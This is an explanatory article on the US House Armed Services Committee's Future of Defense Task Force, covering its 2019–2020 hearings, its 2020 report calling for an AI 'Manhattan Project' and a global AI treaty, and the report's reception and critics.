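# The House Armed Services Committee's Future of Defense Task Force and its 2020 report on AI

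## How the task force was formed and did its work, 2019 to 2020

The Future of Defense Task Force was a temporary panel of four Democrats and four Republicans from the US House Armed Services Committee. Seth Moulton, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, co-chaired it. It met between October 2019 and April 2020 and delivered its report in September 2020. The Future of Defense Task Force (2020) urged the United States to "win the artificial intelligence race", using as a model the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The task force is remembered mostly for that line. Its next recommendation was that the United States lead the creation of a global treaty on AI.

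### The committee, the money and some vocabulary

The House Armed Services Committee oversees the military and drafts the House's version of the yearly defense authorization act. The act sets defense policy and authorizes spending, but the money comes from separate appropriations laws, which the Appropriations Committee writes. According to the *Report on the Activities of the Committee on Armed Services* (2020), the committee's predecessors also controlled military appropriations from 1885 until 1920, when the House returned all appropriations to the Appropriations Committee. So even if the task force persuaded its parent committee that the Pentagon should buy something, the appropriators could still refuse to pay for it.

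Much of the task force's work concerned how the Pentagon buys things, a field with its own terms. A program of record has its own line in the Pentagon's budget and long-term plan. Without that line, a technology may do well in every test and still have no steady customer. The most expensive weapons programs are called Major Defense Acquisition Programs and fall under the strictest legal rules on reporting and review. A legacy platform is an older weapon system, such as a ship or aircraft type, that the military pays to keep in service. The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in 2018 to spread the use of AI across the services.

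After nearly two decades of focusing on counterterrorism, the Pentagon had also changed its priorities by 2019. Its 2018 National Defense Strategy put competition with China and Russia first. In 2017, China's government had published a plan to become the world's leading power in AI by 2030. Moulton cited that plan when he opened the task force's first hearing, and added that "the country that wins this race will write humanity's values."

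### Formation and legal standing

The committee's chairman, Adam Smith, a Democrat from Washington, and its senior Republican, Mac Thornberry of Texas, created the task force on October 16, 2019, and announced its activation on October 18. In the announcement, the House Armed Services Committee (2019) chartered it to "review U.S. defense assets and capabilities" and to "assess the state of the national security innovation base", meaning the laboratories, universities, contractors and commercial technology companies that new weapons depend on. The committee's leaders may set up a task force for a subject that falls under more than one subcommittee or that members think deserves special attention.

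The task force had limited powers. Under the committee's Rule 5, a task force lasts three months, and the chairman and the senior minority member can renew it for three more if both agree in writing. It can take testimony but has no legislative jurisdiction, so it cannot put a bill or an amendment to the House, though its members can still propose them in the full committee. The rule also requires every task force to have equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a balance Moulton later cited as a sign of the group's bipartisanship. The group departed from the rule by sharing the chair, since the rule provides for a chairman and a ranking minority member.

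Moulton said the task force was needed because too few people were asking "big-picture, long-range questions" about defense, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *House Armed Services Committee Forms Task Force to Study Future Defense Needs*. He had recently lost a forum for such questions when Democrats, on taking control of the House in 2019, abolished the committee's oversight and investigations subcommittee, where he had been the senior Democrat. According to Defense Daily, the co-chairs wanted to look 30 years ahead, rather than the committee's usual 12 months, and planned to concentrate on AI, biotechnology and hypersonic weapons. Moulton was also puzzled that the Pentagon had made so little use of the freedom to innovate that Congress had already given it.

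### The members

Many members of the task force had military or Pentagon experience. Moulton had served in Iraq as a Marine, and Banks was a Navy reservist. Both had deployed since 2001, and Banks told the Washington Examiner in *'We've both been downrange'* (2019) that this gave them a different perspective. Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, was an engineer and former science teacher who had worked on command and control in the Air Force. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, had worked in intelligence and then at the Pentagon. Michael Waltz, a Florida Republican and the first Green Beret in Congress, had been a senior Pentagon official and also sat on the House science committee.

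Of the other three members, Paul Mitchell, a Michigan Republican, came from private business and knew venture capital. Scott DesJarlais, a Tennessee Republican, was a physician. Susan Davis of California was listed directly after Smith among the committee's Democrats. Brookings, in its notice for an event on the report, *The Future of Defense Task Force's final report* (2020), called the members "distinguished veterans and intelligence professionals", which fits five of the eight.

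### The first hearing: the valley of death

The task force held the first of its two public hearings on October 29, 2019. The transcript is the House Armed Services Committee's *Theories of Victory* (2020). The two witnesses were Michèle Flournoy and Jim Talent. Flournoy had run the Pentagon's policy office from 2009 to 2012 and had since co-founded a consulting firm, WestExec Advisors. Talent, a former Republican senator, was co-chairing a Reagan Institute task force on the innovation base.

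Flournoy called the technology race with China the main competition the United States faced. Under Beijing's doctrine of civil-military fusion, Chinese companies and laboratories must share any militarily useful advance with the army, and Flournoy wanted the United States to respond without copying the doctrine. On AI, Flournoy proposed that the Secretary of Defense set each service the goal of fielding its first units designed around teams of people and intelligent machines within the Pentagon's multi-year budget plan.

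Flournoy said the obstacle was the "valley of death" between a successful prototype and a program of record. For example, a company that makes small AI-enabled drones had won the military's prototype contests in fiscal year 2019, and officials promised it a place in a program of record in 2021. It needed $10 million to $20 million to survive until then, but no part of the budget could legally provide money for the year between. Investors who see this happen tell their other companies to stay out of defense. Flournoy suggested a flexible fund for which companies could compete during the gap. She thought it would be even better for the Pentagon to commit publicly to spending, say, $10 billion on AI over five years, because a visible market would attract more private money than small government investments in single firms.

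Flournoy put part of the blame on Congress. When the Navy asks for a handful of unmanned undersea vehicles to work out how to use them, Flournoy said, some committees ("not this one") refuse the money until it has already done so. In a written answer, Flournoy identified the obstacle as "some appropriators". This was awkward for the task force because its parent committee does not control appropriations.

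The money for new technology would have to come partly from legacy platforms. For each major program, Flournoy proposed asking at what point buying one more ship or aircraft is worth less than spending the same money to protect and connect those already in the fleet. Mitchell asked which programs to start with, and Waltz asked a similar question. Flournoy named none, either at the hearing or in the written reply to Waltz, and instead pointed to the Marine Corps, whose commandant had begun to rethink its amphibious ships. Nobody challenged the principle, perhaps because nobody had to apply it to a program with a factory in a member's district.

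Talent was more concerned with fear of failure. Officials who try unproven technology worry that Congress will make them answer for it at a hearing if it does not work. Talent said that if all their experiments succeed over the next five or ten years, they are probably not experimenting enough.

Moulton also asked how rules for using new technology could keep up with the technology. Flournoy recommended the AI principles drafted by the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside technologists who advise the Pentagon. In a written question, Houlahan doubted that the single AI ethicist the Pentagon was looking to hire would be enough. Flournoy replied that the United States should keep a leading role in setting the rules for ethical use. No witness at either hearing mentioned a treaty on AI, and these answers give little support to the task force's later recommendation of one.

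### The second hearing: "buy more"

Three people from industry testified on February 5, 2020, as recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Supercharging the Innovation Base* (2022). Eric Fanning, a former Secretary of the Army, led the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade association for aerospace and defense companies. Raj Shah chaired a start-up, Arceo.ai, and had run the Pentagon office now called the Defense Innovation Unit, which seeks out commercial technology for the military. Chris Brose, a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, was chief strategy officer of Anduril, a defense technology company.

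Brose thought Washington was overthinking the problem. New companies need revenue, he said, so if the Pentagon values AI and autonomous systems, "you have to buy more of them." The country had 107 major defense firms at the end of the Cold War and five by the end of the 1990s. Of the new companies that sought government work between 2001 and 2016, 40 percent were gone after three years and nearly 80 percent after ten. Brose said companies could win small contracts more easily than ever, but it had never been harder to turn one into a large contract by displacing an established program.

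Shah said the Pentagon spent less than $500 million a year with venture-backed start-ups and less than $1 billion on "true AI research", out of $243 billion for procurement and research. He proposed a tenfold increase in the budgets of the efforts that were working, including the Defense Innovation Unit and the JAIC. A young company has to show investors progress every 12 to 18 months, and the Pentagon's budget process moves more slowly. Fanning added that the valley of death also hurts large contractors, because they can lose the small suppliers they depend on.

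Brose did not want the government to act as a venture capitalist; he thought it should hold trials and buy the winning products. Shah disagreed, and thought it had to get involved earlier. When he was in government, his office approached a company that predicted when energy equipment would need repair, and asked it to try using the paper maintenance records of the E-3 Sentry, a radar aircraft. Shah said that the week before the hearing, the company had won a program of record worth close to $100 million for a product it might never have built without that early approach.

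Brose also said AI would let machines take over much of the work of understanding a battle, deciding and acting, and that commanders would delegate more to them. Moulton and Mitchell both followed up on this and asked about communications links, but nobody asked what happens when such a system makes a mistake.

### Who the task force heard, and who it did not

Brose was recommending that the Pentagon buy more of what his own employer made, and Fanning represented companies that depend on defense contracts. Shah ran a technology start-up. Flournoy's firm was a consultancy, and she told members that her work brought her into contact with technology companies interested in national security. Only Talent appeared for a policy institute. Three of the five public witnesses, Talent, Shah and Brose, had also served on the Reagan Institute task force with Banks, a co-chair. These ties do not disprove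 the valley of death, and Fanning, who spoke for established manufacturers as well as newcomers, described the same gap. But they do mean that the hearings recorded a diagnosis several people in the room already shared, and did little to test it.

The Future of Defense Task Force heard from a wider range of people in its closed sessions than in its public hearings. The committee counted 19 task force meetings and hearings in all, and members received classified briefings each Wednesday the House was in session. The task force's report named 24 briefers. Fourteen came from the Pentagon or the armed services, including Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, director of the JAIC, and Michael Brown, director of the Defense Innovation Unit. The rest included two analysts from the RAND Corporation, a nuclear weapons specialist from the Congressional Research Service, Elsa Kania of Georgetown University's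 Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the head of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

The witness and briefer lists include no human rights or civil liberties organizations, campaigns against autonomous weapons, or outside groups that scrutinize defense spending. The lists do not cover everyone the members met while traveling, so they may have spoken with some such critics. But the public record contains no argument against racing for AI.

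Members made five trips: to a security conference in Halifax; to another in Munich; to Vietnam, Cambodia and Thailand; to US Africa Command in Germany and on to Djibouti and Kenya; and to technology centers in Silicon Valley and Boston. Moulton came back from Southeast Asia struck by the reach of Chinese companies such as Huawei, and Banks reported that people there wanted Western alternatives.

### The end of the mandate and the wait for the report

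In October 2019 the co-chairs expected to publish the report in about six months. Smith and Thornberry renewed the task force on January 15, 2020, and its second term ended on April 15. By then the pandemic had prevented a third hearing, "Battlefield Perspectives", and a sixth trip, to NATO headquarters and several Arctic states. On March 30 Smith also called off the full committee's April 30 session to amend and vote on the year's defense bill, citing federal guidance on social distancing, according to Roll Call's *House Armed Services delays NDAA markup amid coronavirus pandemic* (2020). Moulton told Inside Defense that the outbreak had made the timing of that year's defense legislation uncertain.

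The House Armed Services Committee's activity report attributes the hearing and trip that did not take place to the pandemic's disruption. It does not explain why the final report came out five months after the task force's mandate ended. Work on the text continued over the summer, since one footnote cites a Congressional Research Service study dated August 25, 2020. At a Hudson Institute event after publication, the host called the report "about a year-long study".

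In February, Slotkin had said that the group wanted recommendations it could use in the coming defense authorization act. Because of the wait, the eight members didn't submit their report to Smith and Thornberry until September 23, more than two months after the committee filed its own report on that bill on July 9. The task force's report became public on September 29.

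## What the September 2020 report recommended

The eight members of the Future of Defense Task Force signed a report that has no legal force. It is a committee print, a text that a congressional committee publishes for information, and the task force called it a white paper, "neither exhaustive nor conclusive". Members meant it as a roadmap for the next 30 to 50 years. It contains 11 findings and 14 recommendations, and Nextgov's *Lawmakers push for 'attitudinal' shift at the Pentagon in new report* (2020) gives its length as 81 pages.

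In a later review, the co-chairs of the Future of Defense Task Force (2022) split the 14 recommendations into 55 smaller ones. Only four of the 55 are mainly about AI: three changes to how the Pentagon buys weapons, and the treaty. Another lists AI among the industries that need closer screening of foreign investment.

### The findings

Members judged China the most significant threat to the United States over the next 20 to 30 years, and Russia the most immediate one. They expected Russia's weak economic prospects to reduce its power over the same period. They wrote that the lead the United States held after the Cold War had narrowed, and that new technologies were making traditional battlefields "increasingly irrelevant". They therefore wanted the Pentagon to prioritize new technology over maintaining legacy platforms, and to be more aggressive in testing its new ideas for fighting.

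Two of the report's findings lead to its AI recommendations. One is that losing the race in AI and biotechnology to China would carry economic, political and ethical risks for decades. The other is that the United States and its democratic allies must "set and enforce the terms and norms" for technologies that can be abused. The remaining findings concern alliances, public research, education, cooperation with private companies and the worldwide rise of authoritarian government. Members wanted diplomacy to lead the response to that rise.

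### Recommendation I: the AI race

The Future of Defense Task Force wrote that the United States "must undertake and win the artificial intelligence race," with the Manhattan Project as its model. It said the country should do this by leading in both the invention and the use of AI "while establishing the standards for its public and private use."

The explanation that follows is more modest. Members acknowledged that the Pentagon had raised its spending on AI and set up the JAIC. The remaining problem, as they saw it, was "cultural resistance to its wider adoption", and they proposed three measures against it:

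- Every Major Defense Acquisition Program must evaluate at least one AI or autonomous alternative before it receives funding.
- Every new program of that kind must be "AI-ready" and must fit joint all-domain command and control, the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the services in one network.
- The Pentagon gets wider authority to evaluate mature technology that already meets a military need, so that major programs cost less, run less risk and deliver equipment sooner.

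Suppose the Army wants a new armored vehicle to carry infantry. Before the program is funded, planners might compare an upgrade of the current vehicle, a new crewed vehicle, and a self-driving one. Evaluating the self-driving vehicle meets the requirement. Planners can still reject it, perhaps because it cannot yet cross rough ground without help.

If the Army picks the crewed design, it could still field the vehicle without AI, but its engineers must make it "AI-ready", a term the task force did not define. The term could reasonably mean that the vehicle has spare computing power, sensors that record usable data, and software open enough for the Army to add a target-recognition program later, for example. The vehicle would also have to exchange data with the joint network, so that the crew could receive sightings from a drone and send their own to an artillery battery. Because the recommendation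 covers planned networks as well as existing ones, the engineers would be designing partly for connections that did not yet exist. The measure on mature technology would help if a company already sold a driving system that worked on mining trucks, since the Army could test that system before paying to develop its own.

The wording also leaves gaps. The requirement to consider an AI alternative applies to "every" major program, while the one on AI-readiness applies only to new ones. It is unclear whether a ship already in production would need a new comparison before its next year of funding. Members also did not say who would judge whether a program had seriously evaluated the AI option. An office that dislikes the idea could meet the requirement with a weak study, which is a real risk if the problem is cultural resistance.

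The task force named no budget, laboratory, director or deadline for its version of the Manhattan Project, and did not say what winning would mean. Members wrote that China was spending "billions" and cited the Pentagon's $3.2 billion request for hypersonic research in fiscal year 2021, but they gave no figure for US spending on AI anywhere in the report. Shah and Flournoy had each given them a figure for AI at the hearings, but neither figure appears in the report.

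The report mentions the Manhattan Project in two other places, once as a breakthrough from government-funded research and once as a program that benefited from immigrant scientists. In their prologue, the co-chairs list the Marshall Plan, the polio vaccine and the Mercury and Apollo space programs as great national efforts, but not the Manhattan Project. The analogy that made the report known seems to have been a way to convey urgency rather than a plan for an organization.

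### Recommendation II: a global treaty

The treaty proposal begins from the country's "commitment to human rights". The Future of Defense Task Force wanted the United States to lead in drafting and ratifying a global treaty on AI that would set "guardrails and protections" for both civilian and military use. It attached four conditions:

- Democratic nations should lead in creating the treaty, which would establish accountability, encourage collaboration and transparency, ensure fairness and limit harmful uses of AI.
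- The treaty should include an international code of ethics, with privacy protections that secure personal freedom around the world.
- Its parties must be able to amend it as the technology advances.
- The goal must be for every nation to sign, above all those that develop and use AI.

Members named three existing treaties as models. The Geneva Conventions protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians but do not restrict most weapons, so an AI treaty modeled on them would regulate conduct in war. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons and provides for international inspections, and an AI treaty like it would prohibit certain systems. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while the others give up the right to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. An AI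 treaty of this kind would allow only some countries to have certain systems. The task force did not choose among the three models, and the four conditions include no ban, inspections or penalties.

Members argued for the treaty only briefly, in a passage on ethics. They wrote that advances in AI "will likely require a global compact" along the lines of the same three treaties, but cited no source for this. They singled out the loss of personal liberty as the danger, and did not mention accidents with AI or systems that escape human control in arguing for the treaty. Recommendation I comes with three measures that Congress could write into a defense bill, but for the treaty members named no negotiating forum, responsible department or first step. The House has no part in approving treaties, which need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

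### Do the race and the treaty fit together?

The case for racing to lead in AI depends on a single claim, that the winning nation will hold a "critical, and perhaps insurmountable, military and economic advantage". The Future of Defense Task Force gave no source for this claim. For its more general statements about the reach of AI, it relied on the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent commission that Congress created in 2018. The task force also predicted "algorithmic warfare", in which AI systems fight each other so fast that data, computing power and secure connections matter more than the size of an army.

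AI could matter that much without giving the winner a permanent lead. Members noted elsewhere that private companies were developing large parts of the new technology, so other states and even non-state groups would get access to it. They also complained at length that China was stealing American intellectual property. Both points suggest that rivals can catch up.

Concern about surveillance connects the report's case for competing with China in AI to its proposal for a treaty. Task force members described China as a primary exporter of surveillance technology and feared that its exports would spread data collection and human rights abuses. On this view, if China led in AI, its products would spread its methods of government to other countries. But members also reported that more than a third of all countries, including many Western-style democracies, already used some form of AI surveillance.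 A privacy code of the kind they proposed would therefore restrict some of the governments they wanted to write it.

Task force members were more cautious about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. They wrote that such weapons might spare civilians by distinguishing them from combatants more accurately, but that an attacker might also use them indiscriminately on a "horrific" scale. About 25 countries had called for a ban, which the United States opposed. Pentagon guidance required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and members noted that "appropriate" was open to broad interpretation. They took no position on the ban, asked policymakers to weigh the consequences, and did not mention these weapons in their treaty recommendation.

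The task force proposed an AI treaty that would limit harmful uses but leave countries free to build better systems, so the United States could pursue it while trying to lead in the technology. A strong position might even help American negotiators. Rivals can make treaties while they compete. The United States signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, during its arms race with the Soviet Union. The task force itself called Russia the most immediate threat, but it also praised New START, the treaty that limits American and Russian nuclear forces, and wanted to extend it.

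Members wanted every country that develops AI to sign the treaty, including China, the rival they meant to beat, but they wanted democracies to lead the drafting and the text to include privacy protections. They offered no reason why China would accept such terms. Their own premise makes agreement less likely, since a government that expects the winner of the AI race to gain an insurmountable advantage has little reason to accept limits before the race is over. Members also did not discuss what inspectors would count in software, whereas New START deals with missiles and warheads, which can be counted. The treaty is compatible with Recommendation I unless it restrains the race itself, which would conflict with the reasoning behind that recommendation.

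### Old weapons, new suppliers

The Future of Defense Task Force argued that the military was spending too much on legacy platforms, and repeated a forecast by Flournoy and a co-author that these would still make up 70 percent of the military's systems in 2030. It asked Congress to commission two studies, one from the RAND Corporation or a similar body and one from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The studies would assess how well weapons, bases and the organization of the forces would withstand threats over the next 50 years. A panel from Congress, the Pentagon and the defense industry would then recommend what to retire, replace or rebuild.

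This put off the choice that Flournoy had also declined to make at the first hearing. Members criticized buying patterns and pointed out that the F-35 fighter is of little value if the military cannot protect and supply its bases, but they named no program for retirement. They also gave the industry that builds the platforms seats on the deciding panel, although the co-chairs had warned in their prologue against "the political and military-industrial loyalties of the past".

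The purchasing reforms closely follow the hearings. Members wanted lighter rules for companies new to defense and a buying process that runs in repeated cycles, like software development. They wanted programs of record to fund emerging technology with "a less-than-perfect success rate", which was Talent's point about failure. They also asked Congress to restore the Rapid Innovation Fund, which had paid for technologies late in their development. This proposal resembles the bridge across the valley of death that Flournoy had described, and it is more concrete than most of what they wrote about AI.

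### People, supply chains and diplomacy

The Future of Defense Task Force looked to schools and immigration to address a shortage of scientists and engineers. In 2017, foreign-born students earned 54 percent of the master's degrees and 44 percent of the doctorates that US universities awarded in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The task force wanted more visas for such students. Its members also accused China's government of using some of its citizens in the United States to steal technology, so they insisted on stronger protection of research and on security vetting that begins in graduate school. They endorsed only two bills by name, both on this subject. One would help US-educated experts stay and work on critical technologies, and the other would strengthen computer science and related skills in the Pentagon's workforce.

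The task force proposed an intelligence center under the Director of National Intelligence to watch for weak points in supply chains, and incentives to bring manufacturing back to the United States. It also proposed an independent agency to set cybersecurity standards for defense contractors, with the power to fine those that didn't meet them. The co-chairs left out the fines when they restated the proposal in 2022.

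Other recommendations went beyond the Pentagon. Members asked for paid year-of-service programs for young people, student loan relief for those who serve, and more civics teaching. They wanted closer ties with NATO, Asian partners, and countries in Africa and Latin America. They also called on Congress to replace the 2001 authorization for the use of military force.

The task force's most surprising recommendation, coming from a defense panel, was that the State Department should lead national security policy, with its funding and staff "exponentially increased". It cited former Secretary of Defense Robert Gates's observation that the Pentagon employed more musicians in its bands than the State Department had foreign service officers. Schools, visas, student loans and diplomats fall mainly under other congressional committees, so much of this was advice to colleagues over whom the task force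 had no influence.

### The money targets

The Future of Defense Task Force set four spending targets, each expressed as a share or a multiple. The largest was to spend at least one percent of gross domestic product on "basic government-supported research and development", which would have been roughly $210 billion of the economy's $21 trillion or so in 2020. All federal research and development came to $156.0 billion in fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2020). The Pentagon's part was $64.5 billion, according to the same agency's *Appropriations Structure of Defense RDT&E* (2020).

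The size of the proposed increase depends on what members meant by "basic" research. If they meant all government research and development, they were asking for about a third more money. If they meant only research without a particular application in view, the new spending on that alone would have exceeded the whole federal research budget. The Pentagon's basic research received $2.67 billion in fiscal year 2021, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Elsewhere in the report, members counted the Pentagon's science and technology account as basic research, even though it also pays for applied work and early prototypes. The smaller increase is therefore the more plausible reading, but the text is ambiguous.

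That science and technology account had its own target, 3.4 percent of the defense budget. Members attributed the figure to the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, but did not mention how old it was. It comes from the board's *Defense Science and Technology Base for the 21st Century* (1998). Sargent (2018) explained in *Defense Science and Technology Funding* that the board took the share of revenue that high-tech companies typically spent on research and applied it to the Pentagon. In 1998, reaching the target would have cost about $1 billion more a year.

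By 2020 the gap was much wider. Members put US defense spending in 2019 at more than $730 billion, and 3.4 percent of that is about $25 billion. Sargent found that the actual share was about 2.2 percent in 2017, which would be $16 billion on the same budget. Meeting the target would therefore have taken about $9 billion more a year, an increase of over half. The target was also higher than the 3 percent that, according to AIP, a later board study settled on. It is also doubtful that a company's research spending is a good guide for a military's, and Sargent noted that some analysts might make this objection to a similar ratio in the 1998 study.

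The other two targets are harder to convert to dollar amounts. The report called for each service to spend at least one percent of its budget on "the integration of new technologies". The Pentagon reports its research spending in seven categories, and none of them matches that phrase, so a service could have met the target by relabeling existing work.

The last target was a tenfold increase in funding for the Defense Innovation Unit, Army Futures Command, the Air Force's innovation program AFWERX, and similar organizations. It came from Shah's testimony, which also named the JAIC. The Future of Defense Task Force did not name the JAIC, though its term "others" could include it. Members wrote that efforts of this kind amounted to less than 2 percent of the Pentagon's procurement budget. If the share was close to 2 percent, a tenfold increase would bring it to nearly a fifth of procurement,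 enough to threaten many existing programs.

Members did not add up the costs of the four targets. They expected federal budgets to shrink after the pandemic and hoped to find money by cutting legacy platforms. They had left the choice of platforms to the studies and the panel.

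## Reception in 2020 and later calls for an AI Manhattan Project

### What the press took from the report

Most reporters who covered the report in its first days led with either the AI race or the politics of old weapons. Military.com led with the AI race, in an article that a Greek site reposted under the headline *Military Artificial Intelligence: Congress Wants a 'Manhattan Project'*. Defense Daily's *Bi-Partisan Future of Defense Task Force Advises 'Manhattan Project' on AI* did the same, and FedScoop's *Lawmakers call for a 'revolution' to prepare Pentagon for the future* called the Manhattan Project-style push the report's biggest recommendation.

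The New York Times led with old weapons in *Pentagon Is Clinging to Aging Technologies, House Panel Warns* (2020), which the Office of Rep. Seth Moulton reposted. It explained that many panels in Congress had reached similar conclusions, but that their efforts falter because retiring a weapon often means closing factories or bases. Defense News (2020) also led with legacy weapons and wrote that the task force had echoed "accepted wisdom". It added that lawmakers broadly favor retiring old systems but often resist retiring specific ones.

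The phrase "Congress wants" was wrong, because eight of the House's 435 members had signed the report and it committed neither chamber to anything. Nextgov's *Congressional Report Spotlights AI, Emerging Technologies as Future of National Security* (2020) also blurred the difference between these members and Congress as a whole. *Militärische KI* (2020), from the German antimilitarist group IMI, did the same by attributing the report to the US Congress. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, correctly credited "eight members of Congress". Moulton had encouraged the broader reading by claiming "agreement among both parties in Congress about the path forward" in a statement that appears in *House Report Focuses on China, Russia Threat*, from NGAUS, the National Guard's association.

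Some outlets also described the proposal more narrowly than the task force had. The task force wrote that the United States must win the AI race, but FedScoop described a push for the Pentagon to use AI. This reading is understandable, because all three measures attached to the recommendation concern Pentagon purchasing.

The treaty got less attention. Defense News and Nextgov did not mention it, and MeriTalk reported it without mentioning the Manhattan Project. The New York Times questioned the idea on the grounds that nations hold most nuclear and chemical weapons, while criminals, terrorists and teenagers can use AI. A treaty can reach such people indirectly. The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the task force's models, requires governments to outlaw chemical weapons for private persons too. But such a law would be much harder to enforce against software, because anyone can copy it.

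The paper also expressed surprise that Republicans had supported a treaty, because the Trump administration had resisted such agreements on cyberweapons and AI. Banks told the paper that the report was about "pushing for a different path at the Pentagon", and praised Ashton Carter, President Obama's last defense secretary, for bringing in commercial technology. These comments explain his interest in purchasing reform, but not why he signed a call for a treaty.

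### The co-chairs defend the analogy

Moulton and Banks presented the report at the Brookings Institution on September 30, 2020. According to Brookings, Moulton said the first recommendation was not to put a small percentage of money into AI but "literally to have a Manhattan Project-scale effort". At the same event, Nextgov reported, Banks called the task "a lot less about spending more money" and more about forcing the Pentagon to change its attitude. These proposals are quite different, and the report gave no AI budget to show which one the task force meant. Moulton also said that people should think less about numbers and more about what kind of force could meet the new threats. According to GovCIO Media's *Defense Task Force Final Report Underscores Investment in AI*, he said the money would come from cuts to legacy platforms, as the report had proposed.

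The co-chairs faced harder questions at the Hudson Institute on October 30, in an event transcribed as *Rising to the Challenge* (Clark and Patt, 2020). Neither claimed the findings were very new, and Moulton called them "not entirely revolutionary". Banks thought the most significant recommendation might be the rule that every major weapons program evaluate an AI or autonomous alternative. He said that the Pentagon had largely ignored the authority Congress had already given it to try new technology, and that the purchasing process was the one place where Congress could force a change.

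Bryan Clark, one of the two Hudson fellows hosting the event, questioned whether a project to create something new was the right model. If AI is mature enough for every major program to consider it, he suggested, the country might instead need a broad effort to get existing AI into more programs.

Moulton replied that it was "a great analogy". He said that physicists already knew about nuclear technology and had to turn it into something usable before the Germans did, and that much of the research was done at universities. This is only partly right, because nobody had yet produced a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction when the Army set up the Manhattan Project in 1942, so its scientists still had basic research to do. The task force's three purchasing measures look much more like Clark's broad effort than the bomb program.

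Moulton also said that merely fitting existing AI to current uses would be "going backwards". He wanted the military to work out new ways of fighting first, then choose technology to suit them. Dan Patt, the other host, asked how the rule on AI alternatives would achieve that, since major programs usually start from an old concept and improve its performance. He also asked how to budget for exploration when the Pentagon budgets by weapon. Banks answered that the rule was "just the start" and repeated Talent's point about the fear of failure. Moulton pointed to the Marine Corps commandant, who was rethinking how Marines should fight before deciding what to buy. Neither co-chair answered the budgeting question.

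The co-chairs had seen an example of the problem at Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit in Massachusetts. According to Moulton, its young programmers had built a better supply system for the F-35 fighter, and had worked faster than the main contractor, which kept failing to improve the existing one. The co-chairs wanted the other services to copy the unit, but then heard that the Pentagon was thinking of canceling it.

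Moulton also used the bomb analogy to defend the treaty. He repeated Carter's point that the scientists who built the bomb then devoted their lives to making sure nobody used it. Moulton concluded that the United States should lead in writing treaties on AI so that China would not set the rules. The main American plan for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946, however, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later. If AI follows that precedent, a country that builds first and negotiates afterward may find its rival unwilling to stop.

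When Clark later asked about agreements with allies, Moulton described an alliance of technologically advanced democracies. Such an alliance would be easier to form than a global treaty, but it would not bind China.

### Jobs in members' districts

Speaking at Hudson about retiring old weapons, Banks said, "If you leave this decision up to Congress, it will never happen." Companies had worried from the start that the task force would name programs to cut, and Moulton added that colleagues on other subcommittees had worried too. The co-chairs decided that their job was to design a process for choosing those programs, not to name them.

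Moulton admitted that cutting old systems would eliminate jobs and might close installations or even some companies. He said that all eight members had defense interests in their districts and that some of the cuts might be "painful to us personally". He expected investment in new technology to benefit the whole country, but he did not say that the new jobs would go to the places that lost the old ones.

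According to Banks, the members agreed on this part of the report without debate. But they proposed a panel that would only make recommendations, which Congress could ignore. Members of Congress would also sit on the panel. In earlier rounds of military base closures, an independent commission's whole list took effect unless Congress voted it down, so members could not save individual bases.

Michael O'Hanlon, who hosted the Brookings event, also asked about Congress as an obstacle. Moulton hoped the warning that the country was already losing the race would frighten colleagues into acting. Banks did not know whether the report would change attitudes in Congress and placed more hope in its newer members.

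### The chairman and Silicon Valley

Adam Smith, who had helped create the task force, took up some of its ideas in October. He expected defense budgets to stay flat and thought that $700 billion to $740 billion a year was enough to defend the country, according to SD Québec's *Democrats face internal 'fight' on defense spending, says Smith* (2020), a repost of a Defense News article. He thought it was better to ask how to get more for the money. In an interview with Army Times (2020), Smith credited the task force by name when he explained his interest in AI and in command and control. He said that in modern war, a force that the enemy sees first will lose, no matter how many platforms it has or how large they are. Reporters quoted no reaction from Mac Thornberry, the committee's senior Republican, who was about to retire from Congress.

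The report also had support among technology companies and investors. At Banks's request, the Silicon Valley Defense Group, an association of technologists, investors and former security officials, surveyed its members. Its *SVDG Reaction* endorsed the findings and listed the five recommendations the group valued most: lighter purchasing rules, better training for procurement staff, more money for the military's innovation offices, easier hiring of scientists and engineers, and closer work with allies. The list included neither the AI Manhattan Project nor the treaty. The group's members stood to gain from easier access to Pentagon contracts, so its endorsement is weak evidence that the reforms would work. But its priorities do suggest that the people who might have built the technology cared more about getting paid than about a national project.

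### Lofgren's arithmetic

Eric Lofgren, who writes about Pentagon purchasing, published a detailed critique on the blog Acquisition Talk on November 2, 2020. *Some problems with the Future of Defense Task Force report* (Lofgren, 2020) compared the task force's ambitions with how Congress was spending its money.

Lofgren began with the report's timing. The fiscal year 2021 budget was already before Congress and the next one was moving through the Pentagon, so the report could influence the 2023 budget at the earliest, or the 2024 or 2025 budget if the studies of legacy platforms came first. The task force could reply that it was planning for the next 30 to 50 years. Lofgren also noted that Congress could still rework the 2021 budget, but was instead adding $2.4 billion for legacy shipbuilding, $1.2 billion for F-35s and $344 million for MQ-9 drones, about $3.9 billion in all.

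Lofgren was also "pretty underwhelmed" by the plan to have the RAND Corporation and the Government Accountability Office study old weapons. He wanted a target, such as moving a set number of billions of dollars into new technology by the 2022 budget request. Banks's remark that Congress would never make the choice itself is a good reason to ask outsiders, but it does not explain the lack of a target, since Congress could have set a sum without naming any weapons.

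He accepted that the eight members might be sincere, but he thought they could not persuade their colleagues, particularly on the Appropriations Committee. This also puts any service leader who tries to shift money to new technology at risk, because the Pentagon's comptroller or the White House budget office may reverse the change if Congress does not seem to support it.

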